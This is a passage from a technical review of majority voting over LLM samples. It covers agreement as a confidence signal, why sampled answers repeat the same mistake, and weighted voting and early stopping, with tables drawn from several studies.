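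The biggest limitation is the age of the models. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering. In the *HeavySkill* results, GPT-5 Thinking got 85.6% on GPQA Diamond with a single sample. At that accuracy, only 14% of accepted answers would be wrong even if the cutoff were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to current models.

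### Newer models

Ding ran a smaller check on three Claude models, with ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, averaging 0.94, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also had a higher rank correlation, at 0.74 against 0.44. This resembles the GPT-4.1 result, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Opus 4.7 also got only 58% of these questions right, while *HeavySkill* reports 81.5% for Claude 4.5 Thinking on the full test. The choice of questions or the request for a direct answer probably lowered Opus 4.7's accuracy, which would have raised the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong.

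A medical study had contrary results. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each case had images, a short clinical description and five possible diagnoses. The models answered every case 20 times and gave a confidence from 0 to 100% with each answer. The table's last four columns are AUROCs.

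| Model | Voted accuracy | Agreement | Entropy score | Average stated confidence | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate and most repeatable of the four models, and its agreement also predicted correctness best, so greater consistency doesn't always make agreement less informative. For GPT-4o, the oldest model, agreement was not distinguishably better than chance at predicting correctness. With only 94 cases, each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.11.

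The agreement rate overestimated the probability of a correct answer for every model. Its expected calibration error was 0.17 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.21 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4o. The entropy score was better calibrated, but Han and colleagues divided the entropy by the logarithm of the number of options, which was five, while Lyu and colleagues divided it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers that occurred. The two formulas can rank the same two questions in opposite orders. Votes of 3–2 and 3–1–1 score 0.58 and 0.41 with the formula of Han and colleagues, but 0.03 and 0.14 with that of Lyu and colleagues.

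The combined score is the winning answer's share of the votes multiplied by the average confidence the model stated for it. With 12 of 20 votes and an average confidence of 80%, the score is 0.48. It cut GPT-5's calibration error from 0.21 to 0.10. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the combined score can never exceed the agreement rate, and lowering an overconfident score tends to improve its calibration. Han and colleagues also designed the score after seeing these cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

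Althoubi measured the AUROC of agreement for eight open models, with eight samples per question. On MATH-500, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the Qwen3 models, whether reasoning was on or off. On GPQA Diamond, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 across all eight models.

Lucky guesses account for some of the difference. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the GPQA questions right. If it knew a share $K$ of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, then

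$$K + \frac{1-K}{4} = 0.386$$

and $K$ is 0.18. That would make 53% of its right answers lucky guesses. Nothing in a model's own output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so those answers contribute an AUROC of 0.5 at best. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5, or about 0.74. Gemma's measured value of 0.61 is still well short of that, but comparing it with 1 would be unfair.

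### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model how confident it is takes almost no extra computation and works with a single sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement for three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. The table shows average AUROCs.

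| Score | Samples | Math | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Averaging the agreement rate and stated confidence with two samples predicted correctness better than either score alone with eight. This makes sense because the agreement rate of two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence can break the ties. The result hardly depended on how much weight Del and colleagues gave each score.

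Other comparisons differ on which single score is better. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of open-weight models, agreement distinguished between more and less reliable answers about twice as well as stated confidence and had the best Brier score, but it took about ten times as much computation. Stated confidence also changed with the format in which the model had to give it. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), accuracy was 87% in the tenth of cases with the highest agreement among ten samples and 90% in the tenth with the highest stated confidence. In Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions, agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

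The argument for combining the two is stronger than the argument for using either one alone. It rests mainly on Del and colleagues' 17 tasks, with some support from the ultrasound cases. The number of samples also matters for expensive models. In the ultrasound study, 20 answers from GPT-5 took an average of 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens per case, but the scores settled after about ten answers.

### Ranking, review and automatic acceptance

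The evidence supports using agreement to decide which answers a person should check first. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined the share of votes with six other easily computed measures to rank 100 majority answers, each chosen from four samples. Of these answers, 62 were right, including 47 of the 50 with the highest scores. A reviewer who checked only the other 50 would have found 35 of the 38 errors. The ranking was much less useful within that lower half, where 6 of the higher-ranked 25 answers were right and 9 of the lowest-ranked 25.

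Agreement may also help to judge the results of agents that work through many steps. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) cites research by Mehta in which differences between an agent's runs helped to identify unreliable results, even though voting raised accuracy by at most two points.

Reviewing only the questions on which samples disagree misses unanimous mistakes. In Ku's study of 1,037 LSAT questions, GPT-5's five samples disagreed on about 75 questions, and the majority vote was wrong on about ten overall. Reviewing those 75 would probably find few of the ten errors, because the leading models typically repeated a wrong answer all five times, according to Ku.

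Agreement is also useful for deciding how many samples to draw. In a simulation on existing samples, Ding stopped sampling once the answers had reached a consensus. This took an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. For this purpose, agreement only has to predict whether more samples would change the winning answer, which is easier than predicting whether that answer is correct. Agreement has done poorly at identifying the questions on which voting lowers accuracy.

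The evidence doesn't support a fixed threshold for accepting answers automatically. At most about 1% of GPT-5's unanimous LSAT answers were wrong, compared with 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA, so the error rate at high agreement can vary widely across models and questions. A score calibrated on one model can also be poorly calibrated on another. Althoubi trained a formula that combined agreement with five other measures on the Gemma 3 models and applied it to the Olmo 3 models. The formula ranked the Olmo 3 answers about as well as one trained on Olmo 3 (AUROC 0.84 against 0.87), but its expected calibration error was 0.34 instead of 0.10.

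A change of questions causes the same problem. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies a calibration fitted on one set of trivia questions to another set, and notes that it carries no guarantee there. The paper also separates two error rates that are easy to confuse. With a cutoff of 0.8, GPT-4.1 would have released a wrong answer on about 37% of all GPQA results, but 48% of the answers it released would have been wrong, and this second rate is the one that someone who receives an answer needs.

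Anyone who wants to accept answers automatically when agreement reaches a cutoff has to test that cutoff with the same model and prompt, on questions of the same kind that weren't used to choose it. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong takes about 300 checked answers with no errors. If the model or prompt changes, the test has to start again.

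## Why do repeated answers agree on the same mistake?

Samples from one model can all contain the same mistake without influencing one another, because they come from the same distribution over answers. Rolls of a loaded die are also independent, but six keeps coming up. If a model gives one particular wrong answer to a question 90% of the time, two independent samples will both give it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and ten samples will all give it about 35% of the time.

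The near-independence that Bay and Yearick measured therefore does not protect against shared mistakes. The question is why a model would give one particular wrong answer so often instead of spreading its errors over many.

### Questions on which voting lowers accuracy

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy because a model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that don't reason at length, each answered all 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

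| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Single-sample accuracy, all questions | 0.342 | 0.273 |
| Voted accuracy, all questions | 0.369 | 0.313 |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average slightly, because the gains were larger than the losses. When a wrong answer leads, the correct answer's share of the samples is below 50%, so voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 points, and usually by much less. When the correct answer leads on a four-option question, its share may be barely above 25%, so voting can raise accuracy by almost 75 points.

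Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model is right 20% of the time and its most common answer is wrong. On the other four, it is right half the time and its most common answer is correct. A majority vote over many samples lowers accuracy from 20% to 0% on the six questions and raises it from 50% to 100% on the four. Average accuracy rises from 32% to 40%, even though voting makes the model less accurate on 60% of the questions.

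Voting harms a high share of questions mostly because the test is hard for these models. A wrong answer won the vote on about 63% of questions for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Voting lowers accuracy on nearly all of these questions, except those the model never gets right. On a test where the vote is right 95% of the time, voting could harm at most about 5% of the questions.

### Choosing which questions to vote on

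If someone knew the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, accuracy would reach 0.486 for Qwen and 0.440 for Llama. Those figures are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of samples and score the result. A more realistic estimate of the possible gain over a single sample is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

Bahuguna tried to get some of this gain without an answer key. Under one rule, he drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed on it. Otherwise, he used a vote over 64 samples. Accuracy was 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, practically the same as voting over 64 samples every time, but the rule used an average of only 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

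The rule had little chance of improving accuracy. When six of eight samples agree, their answer would nearly always be the most common among 64 samples too, so the rule returns the same answer either way. To do better, it would have to detect when the most common answer is wrong and return a different one.

Another rule averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over each sample and accepted the most common answer among four samples if the average was low. Its accuracy differed by less than 0.001 from that of voting over 64 samples. The average covered about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the model's prose was.

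Bahuguna then looked at the answer letter alone. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of hundreds of millions to one over the next most likely option. The reasoning before the letter seems to determine the answer, so samples probably differ because the model writes different chains of thought.

Bahuguna cannot explain why agreement was such a poor guide to correctness. When at least 75% of samples agreed, the leading answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama did slightly better, at 30.4%, when agreement was below 50%, which Bahuguna finds especially puzzling.

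Llama's result may not need a special explanation. Its high-agreement group had only 35 questions. Llama got 10 right, and one more would have reversed the order. Its single-sample accuracy of 27% was also barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its agreement could hardly reflect knowledge. It is still unclear why a model keeps picking the same answer to a question when it lacks that knowledge.

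### How much agreement follows from a fixed preference

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether independent draws from a fixed preference are enough to explain agreement on wrong answers. They used data in which each question had several runs, a run being one set of 32 or 50 samples with its own vote. Their coverage ratio, which is unrelated to pass@k, takes four steps:

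1. Take the runs in which a wrong answer won, and average their agreement rates.
2. For each of these runs, use the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gives the correct answer and each wrong one.
3. Simulate new runs by drawing independent samples with those probabilities. Keep the simulated runs in which a wrong answer wins, and average their agreement rates.
4. Divide the simulated average by the real one.

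A ratio of 1 means independent draws from a fixed preference would agree as much as the real samples did. A ratio below 1 means the real samples agreed more than the estimated preference predicts.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 0.81–0.93 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Five open-weight Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00–1.01 | 1.01–1.06 |

On GPQA, Qwen3.5-122B's wrong votes averaged about 67% agreement, both in reality and in the simulation. For GPT-4.1, the average was about 87% in reality and 79% in the simulation.

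A fixed preference for each question is therefore enough to explain the open-weight models' agreement. Their ratios slightly exceed 1 because the researchers estimated each preference from only three other runs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to artificial data with independent samples, it produced the same excess to within 0.01.

The lower GPT-4.1 ratios are harder to interpret because the GPT-4.1 samples were collected differently. They come from Ding's study, in which participants wrote their own prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues sampled the open-weight models with one prompt and one temperature.

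Different prompts could lower the ratio even if all samples were independent. Suppose one participant's prompt leads the model to answer 14 in 90% of samples, and another's leads it to answer 40 just as often. Each answer then makes up 45% of the pooled samples, so simulated runs would show about 50% agreement, although each real run had 90%.

Two results fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 mini without a chain of thought had the lowest ratio on both tests, and it had almost seven runs per question to pool, compared with about 2.5 for the others. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between runs, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real data contained.

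Question difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Qwen3.5-122B solved 22% of its AIME problems, within the GPT-4.1 models' range of 12 to 38%, and its ratio was 1.04. But without GPT-4.1 samples from a single prompt, nobody can tell whether the gap comes from the models or from how the samples were collected.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

A reasoning model usually differs from a non-reasoning one in its training data, training method and size. Althoubi avoided these differences by running the same Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B weights with reasoning on and off. The study has 74,944 samples from eight model configurations, and these comparisons use half of them.

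Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model's five wrong answers are 26, 26, 26, 14 and 40, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.3. The table shows averages over the questions on which a model gave at least two wrong answers.

| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
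| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was turned on. Many of the individual differences have wide margins of error, so the evidence comes from their consistent direction. The comparisons involve only two models.

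With reasoning, the model also gives several wrong answers on fewer questions, and those questions may be unusual. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions where the model gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the other nine all showed a difference in the same direction.

These results could arise even if reasoning doesn't make any particular wrong answer more common. Suppose that, without reasoning, a model is right 20% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and makes scattered errors the other 40%. Two wrong answers then match about 25% of the time. If reasoning corrects most of the scattered errors, the model might be right 55% of the time, still give the common wrong answer 40% of the time, and make scattered errors 5% of the time. Two wrong answers now match about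 79% of the time, even though the majority vote has become correct.

The average share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% without reasoning to 14% with it. Among these questions, when the model got the answer right at least once, the vote found the correct answer 10% of the time for the reasoning models and 14% for the others. We would expect a difference in this direction if concentrated errors hurt voting, but it could be due to chance.

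Althoubi says agreement failed in Bahuguna's study because reasoning concentrates errors. That can't be the whole explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

### Larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern with model size. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and all 15 random samples match it in meaning. This test is strict, since even a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample would pass less than half the time.

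In one study, nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. When a larger model makes an error, it is therefore more likely to repeat that error every time.

Agreement between samples can't reveal self-consistent errors, which are by definition wrong answers that every sample repeats. A score based on the entropy of the sampled meanings separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. The activations therefore contain some information about whether an answer is wrong, even when every sample gives the same answer.

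Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, looked at 20-sample votes that failed on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The wrong samples often all gave the same answer, and this agreement was stronger in larger and reasoning-oriented models. Some agreement is inevitable among failed votes, because a vote fails only if a wrong answer gets more votes than the correct one. This alone doesn't explain why the agreement grew with model size.

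A model may also prefer a wrong answer before it starts to reason. Shen and Yao asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then for one with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model repeated it after reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 62% on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The much larger Qwen3-Next-80B repeated 32% and 59% of its initial errors. MuSR has fewer options per question, so more of its repeats would occur by chance. On MMLU-Pro, most of the initial errors changed after reasoning, though not always to the right answer.

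### Attractive wrong options

Researchers have tested two possible causes by changing how attractive a question's wrong options are and where the options appear. Evidence on post-training comes from comparing successive versions of a model, and evidence on errors in the training data is indirect.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes an experiment with six versions of each multiple-choice question. One version puts the correct answer beside the three most popular wrong candidates, all more popular than the correct answer. In another, every wrong option is less popular than the correct answer. As the title states, models favor popular options. This preference would pull every sample toward the same popular wrong answer.

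People can also partly predict which wrong answers a model will favor. For *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, question writers marked some wrong answers in advance as the strongest. The models rated these as more probable than the true answer about two-thirds of the time. The writers didn't vary one feature at a time, so we can't tell from this result why the models favored those answers.

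### The position of the options

The evidence is strongest for the effect of an option's position, because researchers can reorder the options without changing their content. In Ding's shuffling experiment, reordering often changed which answer GPT-4.1 mini preferred. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), reordering 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's.

The same experiment shows that a preference for a certain letter or position isn't the only cause. When the researchers kept the plausible candidates in place and moved only the other options, 15.3% of Qwen's answers and 6.0% of Gemma's still changed. Options that the models gave almost no probability affected their choice among the rest.

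*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example of how the order of the answer options can make a majority vote wrong. Phi-3-mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It chose option A in all four orders the researchers tried, so it was right only when heat came first. In the other three orders, the first option had probabilities of 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68, and heat had the rest. Drawing more samples with any one of those orders would make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

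Pooling samples from all four orders would make heat the winner. Heat has a probability of at least 0.32 in each of the three unfavorable orders, while each wrong option gets a large share in only one of them. The vote changes because reordering changes the distribution the samples come from.

*PageRecall* (2026) used this remedy in a system that answers questions about scientific literature. The system had chosen D, the last option, on 22 of 50 test questions. The researchers then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote. On a separate set of development questions, this corrected two answers and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.2%. The sample is tiny, but both corrections changed the answer from D to another option.

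Training on shuffled options reduces the effect of option order but doesn't remove it. In *Prism-1* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B were trained for three passes on examples with randomly ordered options, and they still changed about 6% of their answers when the options were shuffled.

Option position can't explain repeated errors on questions without options, such as AIME problems. Althoubi also argues that it can't explain why reasoning made wrong answers coincide more on multiple-choice tests, since the model's weights and the options were the same with reasoning on and off. This argument assumes that position matters equally in both modes. Althoubi didn't reorder the options to test that.

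### Post-training

Post-training, which turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant, can make the model's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved after each stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning.

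Fine-tuning on examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the variety in the version that reasons before answering. In the version that answers directly, fine-tuning on examples from more sources removed 38%, and training on preferences removed another 23%. Both versions kept little more than a third of the original variety. Reinforcement learning alone, applied directly to the original model, left 93%.

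The comparison shows that variety fell during post-training, but it can't fully separate the effects of training data and method because the versions differ in both. Some of the loss is desirable, since a model's outputs become more alike when it stops giving wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure whether the remaining wrong answers became concentrated on a single answer.

They also found that turning reasoning off did not restore the lost variety, but they compared the meaning of all final outputs, right and wrong, while Althoubi compared only wrong answers. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. On two sets of math problems, their outputs contradicted one another more often with reasoning off, which they attribute to more varied wrong answers, in agreement with Althoubi's results.

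### Errors in the training data

A model may also repeat a mistake because it learned it from its training data. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), large training sets often contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. The paper also reports that post-training reduces some common misconceptions, so it can remove a frequent wrong answer as well as strengthen one.

Ding's data suggest that many preferences for wrong answers don't depend on a particular prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, with agreement of at least 80%. A learned misconception would produce this pattern, but an attractive wrong option could too.

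Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from fine-tuning as possible causes of self-consistent errors, but leave testing both to future experiments. They found that different models rarely share these errors, which is evidence against widely copied falsehoods being the main cause. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on text that differs only in whether it includes a particular false claim, then compare how often their sampled answers repeat the claim.

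## Can weighted votes or early stopping improve on a plain count?

A plain count gives every sample one vote and uses a fixed number of samples. Weighting counts some votes more than others and aims to get a better answer from the same samples. Early stopping ends sampling once the winner looks settled and tries to get the same answer from fewer samples. It often avoids most of the sampling with little loss of accuracy. Weighting alone changes few answers, and the larger gains come from methods that discard samples or use extra tokens to test them.

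### How a confidence score enters the count

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, propose a weighted vote called Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency. Its most successful version has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ samples as usual.
2. After each sample, add a short prompt that asks the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1. The probability of the token "1" is the sample's score $c_i$, known as P(True).
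3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}$$

4. Add up the weights for each answer and return the answer with the largest total.

The $T$ in this formula controls how much a difference in scores matters. It is separate from the sampling temperature, and Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned it on questions with known answers.

Suppose a model answers the egg problem five times. It gives the wrong answer, 26, three times and the right answer, 18, twice. The scores are invented.

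| Answer | Score | Weight, $T = 1$ | Weight, $T = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.7 | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| 26 | 0.6 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
| 26 | 0.6 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 0.238 | 0.413 |
| 18 | 0.8 | 0.215 | 0.251 |
| **Total for 26** | | 0.547 | 0.336 |
| **Total for 18** | | 0.453 | 0.664 |

The plain vote returns 26. At $T = 1$ the weights are too similar to change that, but at $T = 0.2$ the answer 18 wins. A very large $T$ makes all the weights equal, which reproduces the plain vote, and with a $T$ close to zero the answer from the highest-scoring sample wins. If 26 had been correct, the weights at $T = 0.2$ would have turned a right result into a wrong one.

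Good weights can do more than save samples. Take a question with two possible answers, where a sample is right with probability $p$. Let $w_R$ be the average weight of the right samples and $w_W$ that of the wrong ones. In a large weighted vote, the right answer wins if $p\,w_R > (1-p)\,w_W$, which means

$$p > \frac{w_W}{w_R + w_W}$$

With equal weights, the threshold is one half. If right samples weigh twice as much as wrong ones, it falls to one third, so the vote can succeed on questions that a plain count is bound to get wrong. Taubenfeld and colleagues also calculate that, at $p = 0.6$, this weighting brings a vote to 90% accuracy with fewer than 10 samples instead of 40. Both results assume that every right sample gets twice the weight of every wrong one, which no real score achieves.

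### Comparing samples of the same question

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a weight. For example, a model might be right on 95% of easy questions and 5% of hard ones, and give every answer a score of 0.95 or 0.05 to match. A user could tell from the scores which questions the model is likely to get wrong. But all the samples for any one question would have the same weight, so the weighted vote would give the same result as a plain count.

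Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore paired every right sample with every wrong sample for the same question and calculated how often the right one had the higher score. They tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of reasoning questions. The last column of the table shows how many samples a plain vote needed to match a weighted vote with 10 samples.

| Score | Calibration error | Right sample scores higher | Plain samples needed |
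|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting. P(True) worked best, although it ranked only 62% of the pairs correctly (chance would give 50%).

With 10 samples, weighting by P(True) improved accuracy by 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only for that, accuracy still improved by 0.7% with 10 samples, and by 1.3% of a possible 1.6% with five. Ignoring the count and returning the answer with the highest score reduced accuracy by 4.5% with 10 samples.

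### Discarding samples and testing them again

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each sample using the probabilities the model computes while writing it. At each token, the method averages the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates and reverses the sign. This confidence score is high when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, because the other candidates then have very low log-probabilities. One version averages the score over the last 2,048 tokens of a sample, on the theory that mistakes near the end do the most damage. The method then keeps only the most confident tenth of the samples and takes a weighted vote among them.

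The table compares a plain vote over 512 samples with a weighted vote over all 512 and a weighted vote over the top tenth.

| Model and test | Plain vote | Weighted, all samples | Weighted, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
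| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

In the 14 combinations of model and test that Fu and colleagues report, weighting all the samples never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Keeping only the most confident tenth of samples raised accuracy in 11 of the 14, and the average gain across all 14 was 2.3 points. The average was 5.5 points for DeepSeek-8B but only 0.5 across the other two models. Filtering fails when a model is confident in wrong answers, which is how Fu and colleagues explain the losses for GPT-OSS-120B.

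The math competitions in the table have about 30 problems each, so one problem is worth about 3.3 percentage points. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 repetitions, but every repetition used the same problems, so the averages are weak evidence of how the method would do on new ones. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested the method on web-browsing tasks, where its best version scored 43.8%, against 43.2% for a plain vote.

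In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) gather new evidence about each sample by cutting off its chain of thought after three quarters of its length and having the model write the rest again. The model reproduces right answers more often than wrong ones. On a set of olympiad science questions, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones.

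An answer that appears both times gets a weight of 1. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller weight, such as 1/8. On a question with two possible answers, a pair that differs adds equally to both sides, so only the reproduced answers decide a large vote. The threshold is then the reproduction rate of wrong answers divided by the sum of the two rates. With rates of 66% and 22%, the method would find the right answer whenever a single sample is right more than 25% of the time. (Real rates vary from question to question, and right answers come back less often on hard ones.)

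Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four sets of science and math questions. Their method needed fewer tokens than plain voting to get 99% of the accuracy that plain voting can add to a single sample. The median reduction was 4.6-fold and the largest was 21-fold, counting the tokens in the rewritten endings. The method did worse than plain voting for one model on AIME 2025, where a single sample was already right 90% of the time and voting could add only 6.5 points.

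### Why 280 comparisons found no improvement

Althoubi compared the plain vote with seven weighted ones. Six used a single score as the weight, such as the log-probability of the answer or the length of the text, and the seventh combined all six scores. Each was tried with eight models on five tests, with eight samples per question. None of these 280 combinations beat the plain vote after a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes agreed on 98.5% of 65,576 decisions. In the 1,010 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

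The result is weaker evidence against weighting than it seems. With the correction for 280 comparisons, a single result is significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0002. A test that compares wins with losses can't reach that with fewer than 13 differing decisions, even if the weighted vote wins them all. The average is 3.6 differing decisions per combination, so at most 77 of the 280 combinations can have had 13 or more. Althoubi calls the tests conservative for this reason and relies more on the 98.5% and 56.3% figures.

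Those two figures imply that weighting gained between 0.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gain is 0.2 points if the plain vote was right in every case where the weighted vote was wrong, and 0.9 points if the plain vote was wrong in all 1,010 cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues found an improvement within that range, about 0.8 points for a model with 70% accuracy. They could show that such a small effect was real because they pooled about 150,000 results for each score, whereas Althoubi tested each combination separately on 83 to 500 questions.

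The choice of scores also limited the effect. One of Althoubi's six scores was agreement, which can't change the winner because the answer with the most votes also has the highest agreement. Weights also can't change a unanimous vote. Althoubi's models were right on 84 to 96% of MATH-500 problems with a single sample, so few votes were close.

Althoubi's results don't really conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, whose weighted vote over all samples did no better than a plain one. Fu and colleagues' gains came from filtering, which Althoubi didn't test. Keeping only a tenth of the samples makes little sense with eight, because that would leave less than one. The 280 combinations also don't include any method that regenerates part of a sample.

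Differences between models matter more. In Althoubi's combined score, a higher log-probability for the answer counted as evidence that Qwen3-8B was right when reasoning was off, but as evidence that it was wrong when reasoning was on. Iwase and colleagues saw a similar reversal in Ministral 3 14B. When they paired right and wrong samples from the same question, the right one had the lower confidence score, as defined by Fu and colleagues, in most pairs on all four tests. Anyone who weights votes by such a score should first check, on questions with known answers, that higher scores go with right answers for the model in use.

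### Stopping once the winner is clear

Sampling can sometimes stop early without changing the winner. If the plan is to draw 40 samples and one answer already has 21 votes, the remaining samples can't change the result. Stopping even earlier saves more samples, but with a small risk that the remaining ones would have changed the winner.

Adaptive-Consistency, which *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced, estimates that risk after every sample. It looks only at the votes for the leading answer, $v_1$, and for the runner-up, $v_2$. Let $q$ be the leader's share of the votes that go to either of them in the long run. Before any votes are in, the method treats every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the votes, $q$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $v_1+1$ and $v_2+1$, and the probability that the leader is truly ahead is

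$$P\!\left(q > \tfrac12\right) = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

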